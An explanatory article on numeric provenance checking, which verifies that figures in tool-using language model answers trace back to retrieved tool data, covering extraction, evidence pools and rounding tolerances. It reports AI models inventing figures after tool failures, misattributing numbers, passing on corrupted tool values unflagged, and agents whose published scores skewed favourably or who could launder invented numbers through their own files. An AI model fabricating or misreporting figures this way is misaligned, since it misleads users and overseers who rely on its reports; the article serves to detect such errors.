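# Numeric provenance checking: verifying that figures in language model answers are supported by retrieved tool data

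## What numeric provenance checking is

Numeric provenance checking means tracing each number in a language model's answer back to the data it was supposed to come from. It applies to models that use tools, which are databases, search engines, calculators and other programs the model can run while preparing an answer. If the check finds no source for a number, the system around the model can flag the number, correct it or withhold the answer. Researchers have built or proposed such checks for reports on company filings, for official statistics, and for scientific papers in which AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) describe their own experiments.

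The practice exists because a tool can return the right figure and the model can still print a wrong one.

### From tool call to sentence

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) describe how a tool-using model arrives at an answer. The model starts with a user's question *q*, a system prompt *s* containing standing instructions from whoever deployed it, and a list of available tools. From these it writes a tool call *c*, which names one tool and supplies its arguments, such as an account number. The tool *τ* runs and returns its output, *z* = *τ*(*c*). The model then generates its response *y* from the question, the prompt, the call and the output, as it would generate any other text. The model reads *z*, but no mechanism copies values from *z* into *y*, so *y* can contain a number that has no counterpart in *z*.

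One possible failure is that the model invents a figure instead of calling the tool. *The Agent That Narrated a Number It Should Have Computed*, a developer's blog post on tianpan.co, gives an illustration, not a measured case. An agent with access to a company's analytics database reports last quarter's churn (the share of customers who left) as 4.2% without running a query, while the dashboard shows 6.8%. The fault is easy to miss because an invented percentage doesn't raise an error, unlike a malformed tool call.

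A tool call can also go through but return nothing usable. Sethi and colleagues forced a model to call a tool and then gave it a broken output, such as a bank balance that read "#Zx!!". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, stated a value without any warning in 13.95% of 688 such cases, either inventing one or passing on the garbled field. The results depended almost entirely on whether the output carried an error status. When it did, the model never misled the user under the same prompt. When the status read "ok" and a "redacted" placeholder replaced the value, 45.3% of responses were misleading, a count that also includes refusals on false grounds.

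The most obvious error is miscopying. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) gives the example of a model that reports Philippine GDP growth in 2024 as 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. It treats such errors as a "presentation-layer problem", meaning that the fault is in what the system displays, not in what it retrieved. Recent models seem to copy well, however. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked three agents questions about US company filings and checked whether the digits and arithmetic behind each number matched the source. They did for 99.0% of the scored numbers from Claude Opus 5.5, 98.8% from GPT-6 Astra and 95.2% from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The models only chose the formulas, and the surrounding program evaluated them, so these rates do not show that the models can calculate.

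Arithmetic that a model does while writing is harder to trace. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined research papers by AI agents together with the files the agents left behind. They read 14 numbers from an Opus 5.5 agent that their checker could not certify, and found that the agent had calculated some of them while writing and that these appeared in no file. Such a value may be right or wrong, but the files hold no record of the calculation.

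The model may also copy a number correctly but mislabel it. Zhu and colleagues asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, and GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a Form 13F, the filing in which large investment managers list their holdings, but it is the holding of a single firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Reporting a number from the data as if it described something else is called misattribution. It accounts for about four in five of the unsupported numbers in the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand.

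### A worked example

Suppose that a user asks for a summary of the quarter's sales. The model queries a database, which returns four values:

| Region | Sales (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|
| North | 412.6 |
| South | 287.9 |
| East | 351.4 |
| West | 203.7 |

The four add up to 1,255.6 and their mean is 313.9, but the database returned neither of these numbers. The model then writes:

> North led the quarter with sales of $412.6 thousand, and East came second with $287.9 thousand. All regions together sold $1,255.6 thousand, at a profit margin of 28%.

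This answer contains four claims. A claim is one number in the answer together with the words that say what it measures, so "North's sales for the quarter were $412.6 thousand" is a claim, but "412.6" alone is not. The evidence pool is the set of numbers from tool outputs that a program checks the claims against, here the four values in the table. The pool has to come from the log of what the tools returned, not from the model's account of it, because a model can invent tool outputs. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) analyzed 814 tool invocations by Claude Sonnet 4 and found hallucination, which includes invented tool outputs, in 9% of them.

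North's figure is a correct copy. The 287.9 given for East is in the tool data, but it is South's figure; East sold 351.4. The total is a derived figure, meaning one computed from tool values, and it is correct. The profit margin is a fabrication, because no tool returned a margin and the data contain no costs from which to compute one.

### Four questions about a number

Asking whether a figure is "supported" can mean asking whether the number appears in the data, whether it refers to what the sentence describes, whether the arithmetic behind it is correct, or whether the data are true. A provenance check can fully determine whether the number appears in the data, but it cannot determine whether the data are true. It can verify the arithmetic wherever it can identify the inputs and the operation, and it can verify what the number refers to as far as the tool outputs include descriptions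 of their numbers.

A value match checks only whether a claim's number occurs in the evidence pool, after rounding and scaling, and ignores the words around the number. In the sales answer, 412.6 and 287.9 pass this test and 1,255.6 fails. The test can therefore pass a number that is wrong in its context and fail one that is sound.

Whether a number belongs to its sentence depends on its binding, the link between the number and what it measures. Zhu and colleagues record five parts of it: the entity, the concept (the quantity measured), the period, the unit and the scope, such as whether a figure covers one firm or the group it files with. The database lists "South" next to 287.9, so a program that reads both can detect that the answer says "East" instead. Much real data doesn't state the binding so directly. In a Form 13F, for example, the form's rules determine which affiliated firms count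 towards a group's total, and a reader can't identify those firms from the row with the 256 shares alone.

Recomputation can confirm that 412.6, 287.9, 351.4 and 203.7 add up to 1,255.6, but it cannot by itself confirm that these were the right numbers to add. If the model had left out West and called the result "total sales", the claim would have been wrong even though the addition was correct. In Zhu and colleagues' scoring, correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs passes the value test but fails the binding test.

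Provenance checking does not test whether the retrieved data is true. If a clerk had entered North's sales as 412.6 when they were 421.6, the check would correctly pass 412.6 because it matches the retrieved data. Solatorio states that his protocol does not show a dataset to be true or a model's reasoning to be sound. This limit matters in practice because agents tend to pass on what they receive. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) altered the results returned by a web search, a code executor and a second model acting as assistant, and measured how often the altered content reached the final answer. Some agents questioned the altered result and even mentioned the correct value, but then presented the corrupted value to the user without a warning. A provenance check would have traced that value to the tool output and passed it.

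### The pipeline

Designs differ in detail, but most of the work falls into five steps: extract, normalise, match, derive and decide.

To extract the claims, a program pulls each number out of the answer with enough context to show what it refers to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues keep 160 characters of context for a number in running text, and the row label, column header and caption for a number in a table. If the program misses a number, that number is never checked, and if it misreads one, the model can appear to have made an error.

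Normalising puts the claimed figure and the retrieved figure into the same form. The table's 412.6 under the heading "thousand dollars" and a claim of "$412,600" are the same amount, but the program has to convert one of them before it can match them. The conversion is correct only if the unit attached to the number is correct. In one case Zhu and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5.5 mistook a column in dollars for one in thousands of dollars and reported $542 as "$0.54 million".

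The program then compares each claim with the values in the evidence pool. To allow for rounding, it accepts any difference up to a tolerance. If the check covers binding as well as value, it also compares the labels. North's 412.6 has a source, but East's 287.9 matches a value labeled with a different region.

For claims without a match, the program moves to the derive step and looks for a calculation over tool values that yields the number. The four regional figures add up to 1,255.6, so the total also has a source. This step is easier when the model has recorded its calculations. The agents in NumTrace had to write a formula for each computed figure, so the checker could run the same formula on the logged inputs. Without such a record, the program must infer from the wording, or guess, which operation the model meant.

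The remaining figures are untraced, meaning that the check found no support for them. The profit margin of 28% should be classified as untraced, though not every check does this. An untraced figure can still be correct. In the hand-labelled sample of Alfaqeeh and colleagues, six numbers had no source anywhere in the agents' files. Some were quoted from earlier literature, and others looked like quantities the agent had derived while writing and never saved.

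Finally, the system can release the answer with the doubtful number marked, replace the number with the tool's value, or block the answer. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong number would do.

### Statcheck and the GRIM test

Programs for checking reported numbers existed before language models were used to report them. The best-known ones come from psychology, where researchers used them to find errors in published statistics.

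Statcheck, a package for the statistical language R, checks published *p*-values in four steps, which Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. It first converts an article to plain text. It then extracts each test result reported in the standard format, which gives a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect). Next, it recalculates the *p*-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom. Finally, it compares the result with the printed value.

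statcheck allows for rounding when it looks for errors. For example, if an article reports *t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05, recalculating from exactly 2.0 gives a *p*-value of .055. But the printed 2.0 could be rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives *p*-values from .0498 to .0613. Because part of that range is below .05, statcheck does not flag the result as an error.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight journals and obtained 258,105 test results. Half of the articles with such results contained at least one *p*-value that did not fit its test statistic, and in one in eight the mismatch was large enough that it may have changed the statistical conclusion. The program's weak point was extraction. In 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand, statcheck extracted only 67.5% of the results, mostly because the rest were in tables or had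 an extra figure in the middle of the expected pattern.

The GRIM test (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means) needs even less information. If 25 people each answer with a whole number, their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. The mean could therefore be 3.44 or 3.48, but not 3.47.

Both methods test whether the numbers in a text can all be true together, without access to the data the numbers came from. When statcheck finds a mismatch, it usually cannot identify which of the three numbers is wrong, and it does not flag wrong numbers that happen to agree. The sales answer would pass this kind of test, because North's 412.6 and the supposed 287.9 for East leave 555.1 of the total for the other two regions, and nothing in the text rules that out. Only the database shows that East sold 351.4. The outputs underlying a published article are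 seldom available, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out, but a system that runs a model with tools can keep every output the tools return, which makes provenance checking possible.

Such a check also differs from asking a second model to judge the answer. The check is a fixed program, so it gives the same result every time and can show the tool value it used. A judging model's result may change from run to run and itself needs checking. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as their human annotators, the model accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that came from the wrong source.

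## Which numbers are checked, and against which tool outputs

A provenance check compares the claims in the answer with the values in the evidence pool. The result depends partly on how a program lists each of these. For example, if it leaves out a tool output, correct figures from that output will look untraced.

### Extracting the numbers

Extractors commonly use regular expressions, which are patterns that match sequences of characters. A pattern for numbers typically allows a sign or currency symbol, digits and separators, a decimal part, an exponent and a percent sign. *RAGShield* (2026), a system that checks government documents for manipulated figures, uses fixed patterns because language models handle numbers unreliably. A model might, for instance, fail to distinguish $15,500 in one passage from $15,000 in another.

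The program has to convert the answer to plain text before it can apply the patterns. In the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked, agents often stored a computed value in a LaTeX macro, a named shortcut, and wrote the name wherever the number should appear. The program replaces each macro name with its value before it searches for numbers. It also removes the bibliography.

Thousands and decimal separators easily cause errors. A pattern that matches digits, a point and more digits extracts 255.6 from "1,255.6" and drops the thousand. In German the same amount is written "1.255,6", so "1.255" on its own could mean a little over one or more than a thousand. The program has to infer the convention from the language of the answer or from other numbers in it.

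Number words such as "fifty" and "a dozen" need a separate rule because they contain no digits. A simple word list covers these but misses numerical statements such as "sales doubled". Ranges can also be misread. A program that takes the hyphen in "10-20" for a minus sign reads 10 and −20 instead of a lower and an upper limit. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarms in which its program read the subscript in *S*<sub>*k*−1</sub> as −1.0 and treated the 80 in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. Words such as "over" and "about" should stay with their number, because "over $400 thousand" is true of a value of 412.6 in thousands of dollars.

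The context kept with each number can also cause errors. A fixed window of text is simple but can mix up neighbouring claims. In the sales answer, North's 412.6 and East's 287.9 appear in the same sentence, which is under 100 characters long, so a 160-character window around either number contains both region names. In a table, the row label and column header may be far from the cell, so the program has to parse the table to find them.

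A language model can extract the numbers instead. In *MARCH* (2026), a method in which several model agents check an answer, one agent writes a question for every "critical number", so that the number is the only correct reply. If the answer gives the number of people taking the bar exam in Beijing in 2025, the question must mention both Beijing and the year. For the sales answer, the agent could ask what East sold in the quarter, which separates East's figure from North's. The reply must be a bare number, without a percent sign or a "k" for thousands, so a margin of 28% becomes 28 and the unit is lost unless the question mentions it. The model also chooses which numbers are critical, so it may skip one that matters.

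Even a careful extractor collects numbers that aren't results. Of the 256 extracted numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand, 45 were extraction errors or settings, such as a threshold, a tolerance or a confidence level. Authors choose settings rather than measure them, so the output files may hold no matching result.

### What the check leaves out

Most answers contain some numbers that no tool was supposed to supply. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models produce random numbers, uses an extractor that ignores line numbers, unrelated code and parameters from the prompt. A provenance check needs similar exemptions to avoid flagging harmless numbers, but each exemption also leaves some errors unchecked.

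Years and dates usually state when something happened, so a program may skip checking them. If it discards them completely, it can't detect that an answer presents 2023 sales as 2024 sales. To avoid this, the program can keep the year as context for the sales figure without treating the year as a separate claim. A rule that recognises years by their four digits will also skip quantities such as "2024 units".

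List and section numbers only describe the layout of the answer, but a rule that skips every number after "No." would also skip "No. 2 in sales", which is a claim about the data.

Identifiers such as account numbers, product codes and version numbers don't belong in a numeric comparison, because rounding them makes no sense. A pattern for decimals will still match the version number in "Opus 5.5". Identifiers need a separate check, since without one an answer can pass with a correct balance next to the wrong account number. A program can do this by comparing them character by character.

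Figures from the user's question are harder to handle. If a user asks whether North beat its target of $400 thousand, the answer will probably repeat the 400, which no tool returned. Exempting every number in the question avoids a false alarm here. But if the user writes "I think East sold $300 thousand" and the model agrees, the exemption lets the answer present 300 as a fact. A safer design keeps the user's figures in a separate list and accepts them only where the answer attributes them to the user.

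### Small integers and counts

Alfaqeeh and colleagues extract only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent. They exclude integers because most are counts, indices or years. They also exclude numbers with only one significant digit, since these match too many unrelated values. A long tool output will probably contain a 3 somewhere, perhaps as a page number or row index, so finding one is weak evidence that a "3" in the answer is correct.

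In the same benchmark, an AI judge that reviewed the papers found errors such as a claim of 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs showed 320, and a claim of ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. The checker would miss both errors because it wouldn't extract 400 or ten. It would also ignore the 256 shares that GPT-6 Astra reported for the Point72 group, and the correct total of 2,854,645. Share counts are whole numbers, so a checker for company filings can't adopt this rule.

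Excluding one-digit integers does the most harm when the user asks for a count. Suppose the user asks how many regions sold more than $300 thousand, and the answer is 2, for North and East. The program skips the 2 and has nothing left to check. Including the 2 doesn't solve the problem, because the database never returned that count and any unrelated 2 would match. The program has to count the qualifying rows itself, or accept a small integer only if it matches a field whose label describes the same count.

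### Building the evidence pool

In the protocol that Solatorio describes, a short function builds the pool by taking the chat messages with the role "tool" and storing their data points under an identifier. This works because the retrieval tool already labels each data point. Other tools return files or text, which the program has to parse.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues turn every number in an agent's result files into an entry with a description. The description depends on the format:

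- In JSON, a format of nested names and values, it is the path of names that leads to the number.
- In CSV, a plain-text table, it is the column header and the first fields of the row.
- In a log, it is the whole line.

These rules can lose a label. If the sales database returns a JSON list of records, the path to South's figure might be `rows[1].sales`, which leaves out "South" because the region is in a separate field, `rows[1].region`. The same data in CSV would keep the label, because the region comes first in the row. For lists of records, the program should therefore store the record's other fields as well.

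The program also needs to record which call returned each value. Two calls to the same database can return the same fields for different quarters, and the quarter may appear only in the query. The program can use the query's arguments to label the returned values, but it shouldn't add numbers from the arguments to the pool, since the model wrote them. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026), a framework for trading agents, ties each result to the run that produced it, so an equal value from another run can't support a claim about that result.

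Tool outputs also contain numbers about the tool itself, such as status codes, row counts and running times. A checker can match these to unrelated figures in an answer by coincidence. One paper in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the matching log line recorded that a step took 1.57 seconds. Excluding such fields prevents these matches, but it also leaves the checker unable to verify an answer about how long a query took.

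**Truncated outputs.** Software that runs agents often shortens long tool outputs before passing them to the model. If the pool contains the full output, a claim can match a value that the model never saw. If it contains only the shortened version, the cut may fall inside a number and turn 2,854,645 into 2,854, or leave a JSON record that a standard parser rejects. Wu and colleagues distinguish between what the workspace has stored, what the model can see, and what the checker accepts as evidence. Their shortened summaries state what is missing and where to find the complete output.

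Search can also miss evidence. The agents in NumTrace could send up to six queries, each returning five passages. When Zhu and colleagues tested this setup with standard queries, it retrieved all the necessary passages for only 57% of 512 questions. For questions about an investment manager's three largest positions, the figure was 10%. If an agent answers one of these questions correctly from memory, its number may be in the filings but not in its evidence pool.

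**Earlier turns.** A user may ask for this quarter's sales and then for a comparison with last quarter. If the program checks the comparison only against tool outputs from the latest turn, it can't trace this quarter's figure. But checking against the whole conversation lets yesterday's share price support a claim about today's. The program therefore needs the time of each output as well as its value. In Vibe-Trading, each task starts with an empty evidence set. Reopening a saved result returns the original record, and refreshing it creates a new one with a new identifier.

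Raw data can add thousands of numbers to the set that an answer is checked against, and each one makes it more likely that a wrong number matches something. Alfaqeeh and colleagues exclude JSON lists of more than 20 numbers, CSV files of more than 200 rows and log lines with more than 10 numbers, because a summary result rarely comes from such data. In their labelled sample, this lost none of the 158 numbers that annotators could trace. The rule suits research papers, which mostly report summaries, but it would fail when a customer asks about one order in a table of 5,000, because it would exclude the table that contains the answer. Size is also a practical limit. Of 135 agent submissions, 15 exceeded the checker's time limit because of very large result files, and 16 were too big for the available storage.

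### Why the model's own text is not evidence

If the evidence pool contains text that the model wrote, the model can support a figure by writing it twice. While labelling claims, Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed that their checker was indexing the agents' finished papers as evidence, so a number in a paper could match itself. They removed the papers and their typesetting logs from the evidence. Their rules also exclude code and notes, because a number in an agent's prose or code doesn't show that an experiment produced it.

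A program that checks numbers against every message with the role "tool" can accept figures the model invented. For example, an agent can write 28% into a file and then open that file with a reading tool, which returns the number as a tool output. To prevent this, the program has to record who created each file, and Vibe-Trading excludes any file that the model has written or edited. Summaries shouldn't count as evidence either. When a conversation grows long, Vibe-Trading replaces older tool outputs with summaries to save space, but it still checks numbers against the original outputs.

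Code is a more difficult case. An agent that runs experiments has to write programs, and the checker needs their output as evidence. But a program can also print a constant that the agent chose in advance, and the resulting file looks like any other. Excluding the code from the pool does not solve this, since the constant is in the output too. Hard-coding seems to have been rare in the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, where the benchmark's AI judge recorded a failure in about 1% of its checks for hard-coded values. If there were stronger reasons to suspect it, a system would have to inspect the code or run it again with different inputs.

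### AgentLTL's grounding rule

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, put extraction and evidence selection together and compared the result with a model judge. AgentLTL is a language for writing rules about a trace, the record of an agent's tool calls and their results. Its grounding rule is:

∀ *e* ∈ ent(*a*): *e* ∈ out(*τ*)

Regular expressions extract ent(*a*), the set of identifiers, file paths and numbers in the final answer *a*. A parser extracts the corresponding set, out(*τ*), from the tool outputs in the trace *τ*. The answer passes only if every item in ent(*a*) is also in out(*τ*).

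Although the definition includes numbers, the extractor in the experiment collected only file paths, function signatures and identifiers. The results therefore don't directly measure numeric accuracy, but they show how the choice of evidence affects such a rule. Elkoussy and Perez collected 1,917 valid traces from three models answering 160 questions about where 16 Python projects define a particular function or class. The models could list a directory or read a file, and only files they had read counted as evidence.

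For each answer, the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received the question, the full trace and the answer, and gave five verdicts. It accepted 6.4% of the answers, while the rule accepted 20.9%. The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6% of answers, mainly because both rejected most of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

The published rates don't fit Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats the rule as a necessary but not sufficient condition. If it did, every answer the judge accepted would also pass the rule. But the judge accepted 6.4% of the answers, and the 77.6% agreement rate implies that only about 2.5% passed both checks. The other 4% or so must have passed the judge but failed the rule. The two checks may have used different evidence, since the judge's instructions allowed support from any tool result, including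 a directory listing, whereas the rule required the agent to have opened the file.

The same restriction complicates another finding. With the default prompt, 49.7% of the answers from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the largest model tested, were correct but failed the rule, and no correct answer passed. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that larger models recall the answers from training. But they also report that in many runs the answer came from the directory listing alone. A model that found the right path in the listing would fail the rule just as one that remembered it would, so the failure rate can't be used to tell the two apart.

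The rule also passes answers that contain nothing to check, such as "I don't know", which has no file path or identifier. When a stricter prompt told the models to refuse if they lacked evidence, refusals made up 91.7% of the passing answers from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 71.4% of those from Gemma-4-31B-IT. A numeric check has the same problem whenever its extractor finds no numbers, so it should report "nothing to check" separately from "all claims supported". Zhu and colleagues similarly leave a claim unscored and exclude it from their error rates when they have no reference to check it against.

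### The sales answer as two lists

A pattern for decimals and percentages finds four numbers in the sales answer. With the words that describe them, they give these claims:

| Number | Unit | What the answer says it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 412.6 | thousand dollars | North's sales in the quarter |
| 287.9 | thousand dollars | East's sales in the quarter |
| 1,255.6 | thousand dollars | Sales of all regions together |
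| 28 | percent | Profit margin |

For the last two claims, the program uses the quarter mentioned in the previous sentence as the period. It skips the word "second" in "East came second". That statement is true, since East sold 351.4, but the check hasn't confirmed it.

If the database returned its table as a JSON list in a single call, the evidence pool would be:

| Value | Path in the output | Labels |
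|---|---|---|
| 412.6 | `rows[0].sales` | North, thousand dollars |
| 287.9 | `rows[1].sales` | South, thousand dollars |
| 351.4 | `rows[2].sales` | East, thousand dollars |
| 203.7 | `rows[3].sales` | West, thousand dollars |

The unit comes from the column heading, so the program has to copy it to every entry. The quarter comes from the query. If the database also reported a running time of 28 milliseconds, a parser that collects every number would add 28 to the pool, and the invented profit margin of 28% would match it.

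## Matching a figure to a tool value: rounding, tolerance and units

With both lists ready, the program has to decide when a claim and a tool value count as the same number. Requiring identical digits is too strict because people round. For example, "North sold $413 thousand" is a fair report of 412.6. But a wider tolerance lets through more wrong numbers, and so does every unit conversion the program has to guess.

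### Half a unit of the last digit

The digits of a claim usually show how far its writer rounded, so the program can take the tolerance from the claim itself. Let *v* be the number in the claim, *d* the number of decimals it shows, and *u* the tool value in the claim's unit. The claim matches if

|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ · 10<sup>−*d*</sup>

The tolerance is half a unit of the claim's last digit. A claim of 412.6 has one decimal, so its tolerance is 0.05 and it matches any tool value from 412.55 to 412.65. A claim of 413 has no decimals, so its tolerance is 0.5 and it matches North's 412.6. A claim of 412.7 doesn't match North's value because it is off by 0.1 and its tolerance is 0.05. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use this rule, so an entropy of 0.8749 in an agent's paper matches 0.87487 in the agent's output file. statcheck makes the same allowance for rounded test statistics.

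Scale words change the place value of the last digit. In "2.85 million shares", one unit of the last digit is 10,000 shares, so the tolerance is half of that, 5,000. A program that rewrites the claim as 2,850,000 before counting decimals will find none, set the tolerance to half a share, and wrongly reject the claim when the tool value is 2,854,645.

Claims with fewer significant digits match more easily under this rule. For a number with three significant digits, half a unit in the last digit is between 0.05% and 0.5% of the number. With two digits it is between 0.5% and 5%, and with one digit it can reach 50%, since a claim of "1" matches everything from 0.5 to 1.5.

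A tolerance based on decimal places becomes very strict when a figure has many of them. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations by language models, sets a tolerance of 0.05 for answers with one decimal and 0.005 for answers with two or more. Keeping 0.005 for longer answers is sensible for calculations, where the later digits may depend on how someone rounded an intermediate step, but it is harder to justify for copied figures. If the log contains 0.87487 and a paper reports 0.8712, the claim would pass despite the wrong digits, because the difference is under 0.004.

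### Exact matches and fixed tolerances

The strictest test compares characters, which suits account numbers and product codes but treats "1,255.6" and "1255.60" as different. Comparing numeric values solves this. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, requires its grader to treat 22245.00 and 22245 as equal and to reject 0.12 when the reference answer is 0.125, unless the reference includes a tolerance. Without a tolerance, this test would reject almost every rounded figure in ordinary prose.

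A fixed absolute tolerance accepts any claim with |*u* − *v*| ≤ δ, where δ is the same for all numbers. It works if the values are similar in size and a small difference is equally unimportant for all of them. With δ = 0.01, an accuracy can be off by one percentage point. The same δ rejects 1,256 as a rounding of 1,255.6, but accepts a *p*-value of .045 when the tool returned .054, which changes the result from non-significant to significant.

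A relative tolerance, |*u* − *v*| ≤ ρ|*u*|, grows with the tool value. A common choice is ρ = 5%. For a tool value of 0.840, this accepts claims from 0.798 to 0.882. That range contains 85 numbers with three decimals, and the half-unit rule accepts only one of them. If a baseline method scored 0.810 and a new method scored 0.840, an answer could swap the two scores and both would pass.

The 5% convention comes from tasks in which even a careful answer will be slightly off. Srishankar, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *ChartAgent*, adopt it from earlier work on chart questions. Many of their charts do not print the values, so the system has to estimate them from the height of a bar or the area of a slice. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) allows 5% for calculated answers and reports that re-grading with tolerances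 around 5% changed the results little, which suggests that the exact choice matters little there. A figure copied from a database involves neither estimation nor calculation, so these reasons don't apply. Meng and colleagues nevertheless allow 5% when they compare a number in a paper with a line in an experiment log.

Meng and colleagues' own audit suggests that small differences deserve attention. They re-ran the code behind papers by several AI research systems and confirmed 13 cases in which the paper's main score differed from the new result on the same metric. Nine of the 13 gaps were within 5%. Random variation could explain gaps of that size, but the published scores were consistently the better ones, which chance alone would not produce. For this comparison, they ran each evaluation five times and set the tolerance to max(1%, 3σ/|*s̄*|), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores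 and *s̄* their mean, instead of using a flat 5%. A tolerance based on measured noise makes sense for repeated experiments but not for copied numbers, because copying adds no noise.

Benchmarks can also give partial credit. The grading instructions in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) give half a point to a financial figure that misses the required precision but is within 1% of the reference. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a set of Earth-science tasks for agents, defines a tolerance λ for each quantity and halves the score for every further λ of error. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model tested, scored 22.9 out of 100 when only answers within the tolerance counted and 28.4 with partial credit. The small difference suggests that a slightly wider tolerance would not have made most of the wrong answers correct. Partial credit is of little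 use in a provenance check, which has to decide whether a number has a source.

Whatever the tolerance, a program should apply it. Srishankar and colleagues found that language models acting as judges applied the 5% threshold inconsistently and sometimes missed small deviations.

### The matching modes of Proof-Carrying Numbers

Different figures need different rules. In Proof-Carrying Numbers, a protocol that checks numbers before display, Solatorio defines four matching modes. A policy states which of them apply to a figure, and the figure passes if any permitted mode holds. If *v* is the displayed number and *u* the retrieved value, the modes are:

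- **Exact:** *v* = *u*
- **Rounded:** round<sub>*d*</sub>(*v*) = round<sub>*d*</sub>(*u*)
- **Alias:** *v* · *s* = *u* for some *s* in a permitted set *S*, such as 1,000 for "K"
- **Tolerance with a qualifier:** |*v* − *u*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|*u*|), provided that the claim includes a word from a set *Q*, such as "about"

In the rounded mode, the policy sets *d* regardless of the claim's precision, and the formula rounds both numbers. This can accept claims that the half-unit rule rejects. If *d* = 0, a claim of 5.4 matches a tool value of 5.1 because both round to 5. Under the half-unit rule, the claim fails because its tolerance is only 0.05 and the difference is 0.3. Rounding both numbers can even accept a gap of almost a whole unit, as between 4.5 and 5.49. Yet it rejects 5.4 against 5.6, which differ by only 0.2, because they round to 5 and 6. Setting *d* to the number of decimals in the claim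 removes the problem. Rounding then leaves the claim unchanged, and the result differs from the half-unit rule only when the tool value lies exactly halfway between two rounded values.

The policy also determines how much a claim may be rounded. Solatorio's introduction treats 6% as an incorrect report of 5.7% growth, but in a later example 6% passes under a policy that rounds to whole numbers. The half-unit rule would also accept "6%", though not "6.0%". If readers need the decimal, the policy has to require it as well as set a tolerance. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish such rules with their data. A drug dose might need exact equality, while a statistical agency might allow rounding to one decimal for economic growth.

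Solatorio's fourth mode allows a tolerance only if the wording signals an approximation, since a reader who sees "0.85" rather than "about 0.85" has no reason to expect any error. Zhu and colleagues instead allow every claim a tolerance of half a unit of its last digit, and double it if the claim contains a word such as "about". For the Point72 group's 2,854,645 shares, "about 3 million" is off by 145,355, or 5.1%, so it narrowly fails under a 5% tolerance even though most readers would accept it. It passes under Zhu and colleagues' rule even without the doubling, because half a unit of the last digit is 500,000. "About 2.86 million" is off by 5,355 and passes only because the word "about" raises the tolerance from 5,000 to 10,000. The doubling does more harm with one-digit claims, since "about 3 million" would then match anything from 2 to 4 million.

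### Edge cases

**Truncation** drops digits without rounding. A program that cuts 412.6 to a whole number prints 412, which is 0.6 below the tool value and fails the half-unit rule. People also truncate ages, so someone aged 34.9 is 34. To allow for this, a checker can accept a positive claim if *v* ≤ *u* < *v* + 10<sup>−*d*</sup>. But if it accepts both rounding and truncation for every claim, the range of matching values grows by half. It is better to allow truncation only for quantities that people usually truncate, or after words such as "over" and "more than".

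**Double rounding** happens when two programs round the same figure in turn. Suppose a database stores 3.446, a reporting tool rounds it to 3.45, and the model writes 3.5. Rounding the stored value directly would have given 3.4. With a tolerance of 0.05, the claim fails against 3.446, which is 0.054 away, but passes against 3.45, which is exactly 0.05 away. The evidence pool should therefore contain the value that the tool returned to the model. If only the stored value is available, a tolerance of 0.055 covers both the final rounding (0.05) and the earlier one (0.005).

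Ties have no single correct rounding. Python's `round` turns 0.125 into 0.12, because it rounds exact ties to an even digit, while Excel's `ROUND` gives 0.13. The half-unit rule should accept both, since each is exactly 0.005 away. But ordinary computer arithmetic uses binary numbers, which cannot store 0.12 or 0.13 exactly, so both differences come out slightly above 0.005 and a literal implementation would reject both figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the tolerance by 1 + 10<sup>−9</sup>. Decimal arithmetic, which most programming languages offer, also avoids it.

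**Values near zero** cause trouble for relative tolerances. If growth was 0.004% and the answer says "0.0%", the rounding is correct but the relative error is 100%. When the tool value is exactly zero, dividing by it is impossible. The environmental-science grader described above switches to an absolute tolerance of 0.05 in that case, but then the result depends on the unit: 0.05 tonnes is 50 kilograms, while 0.05 kilograms is 50 grams. Nguyen and colleagues use

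λ = max(τ<sub>abs</sub>, τ<sub>rel</sub>|*u*|, *f*)

where τ<sub>abs</sub> is an absolute tolerance, τ<sub>rel</sub> a relative one and *f* a minimum for the particular field. The tolerance can't shrink to nothing, and whoever sets *f* can take the field's unit into account. The half-unit rule needs no special case for zero, but a match there proves little. A claim of "0.0" matches every tool value between −0.05 and 0.05.

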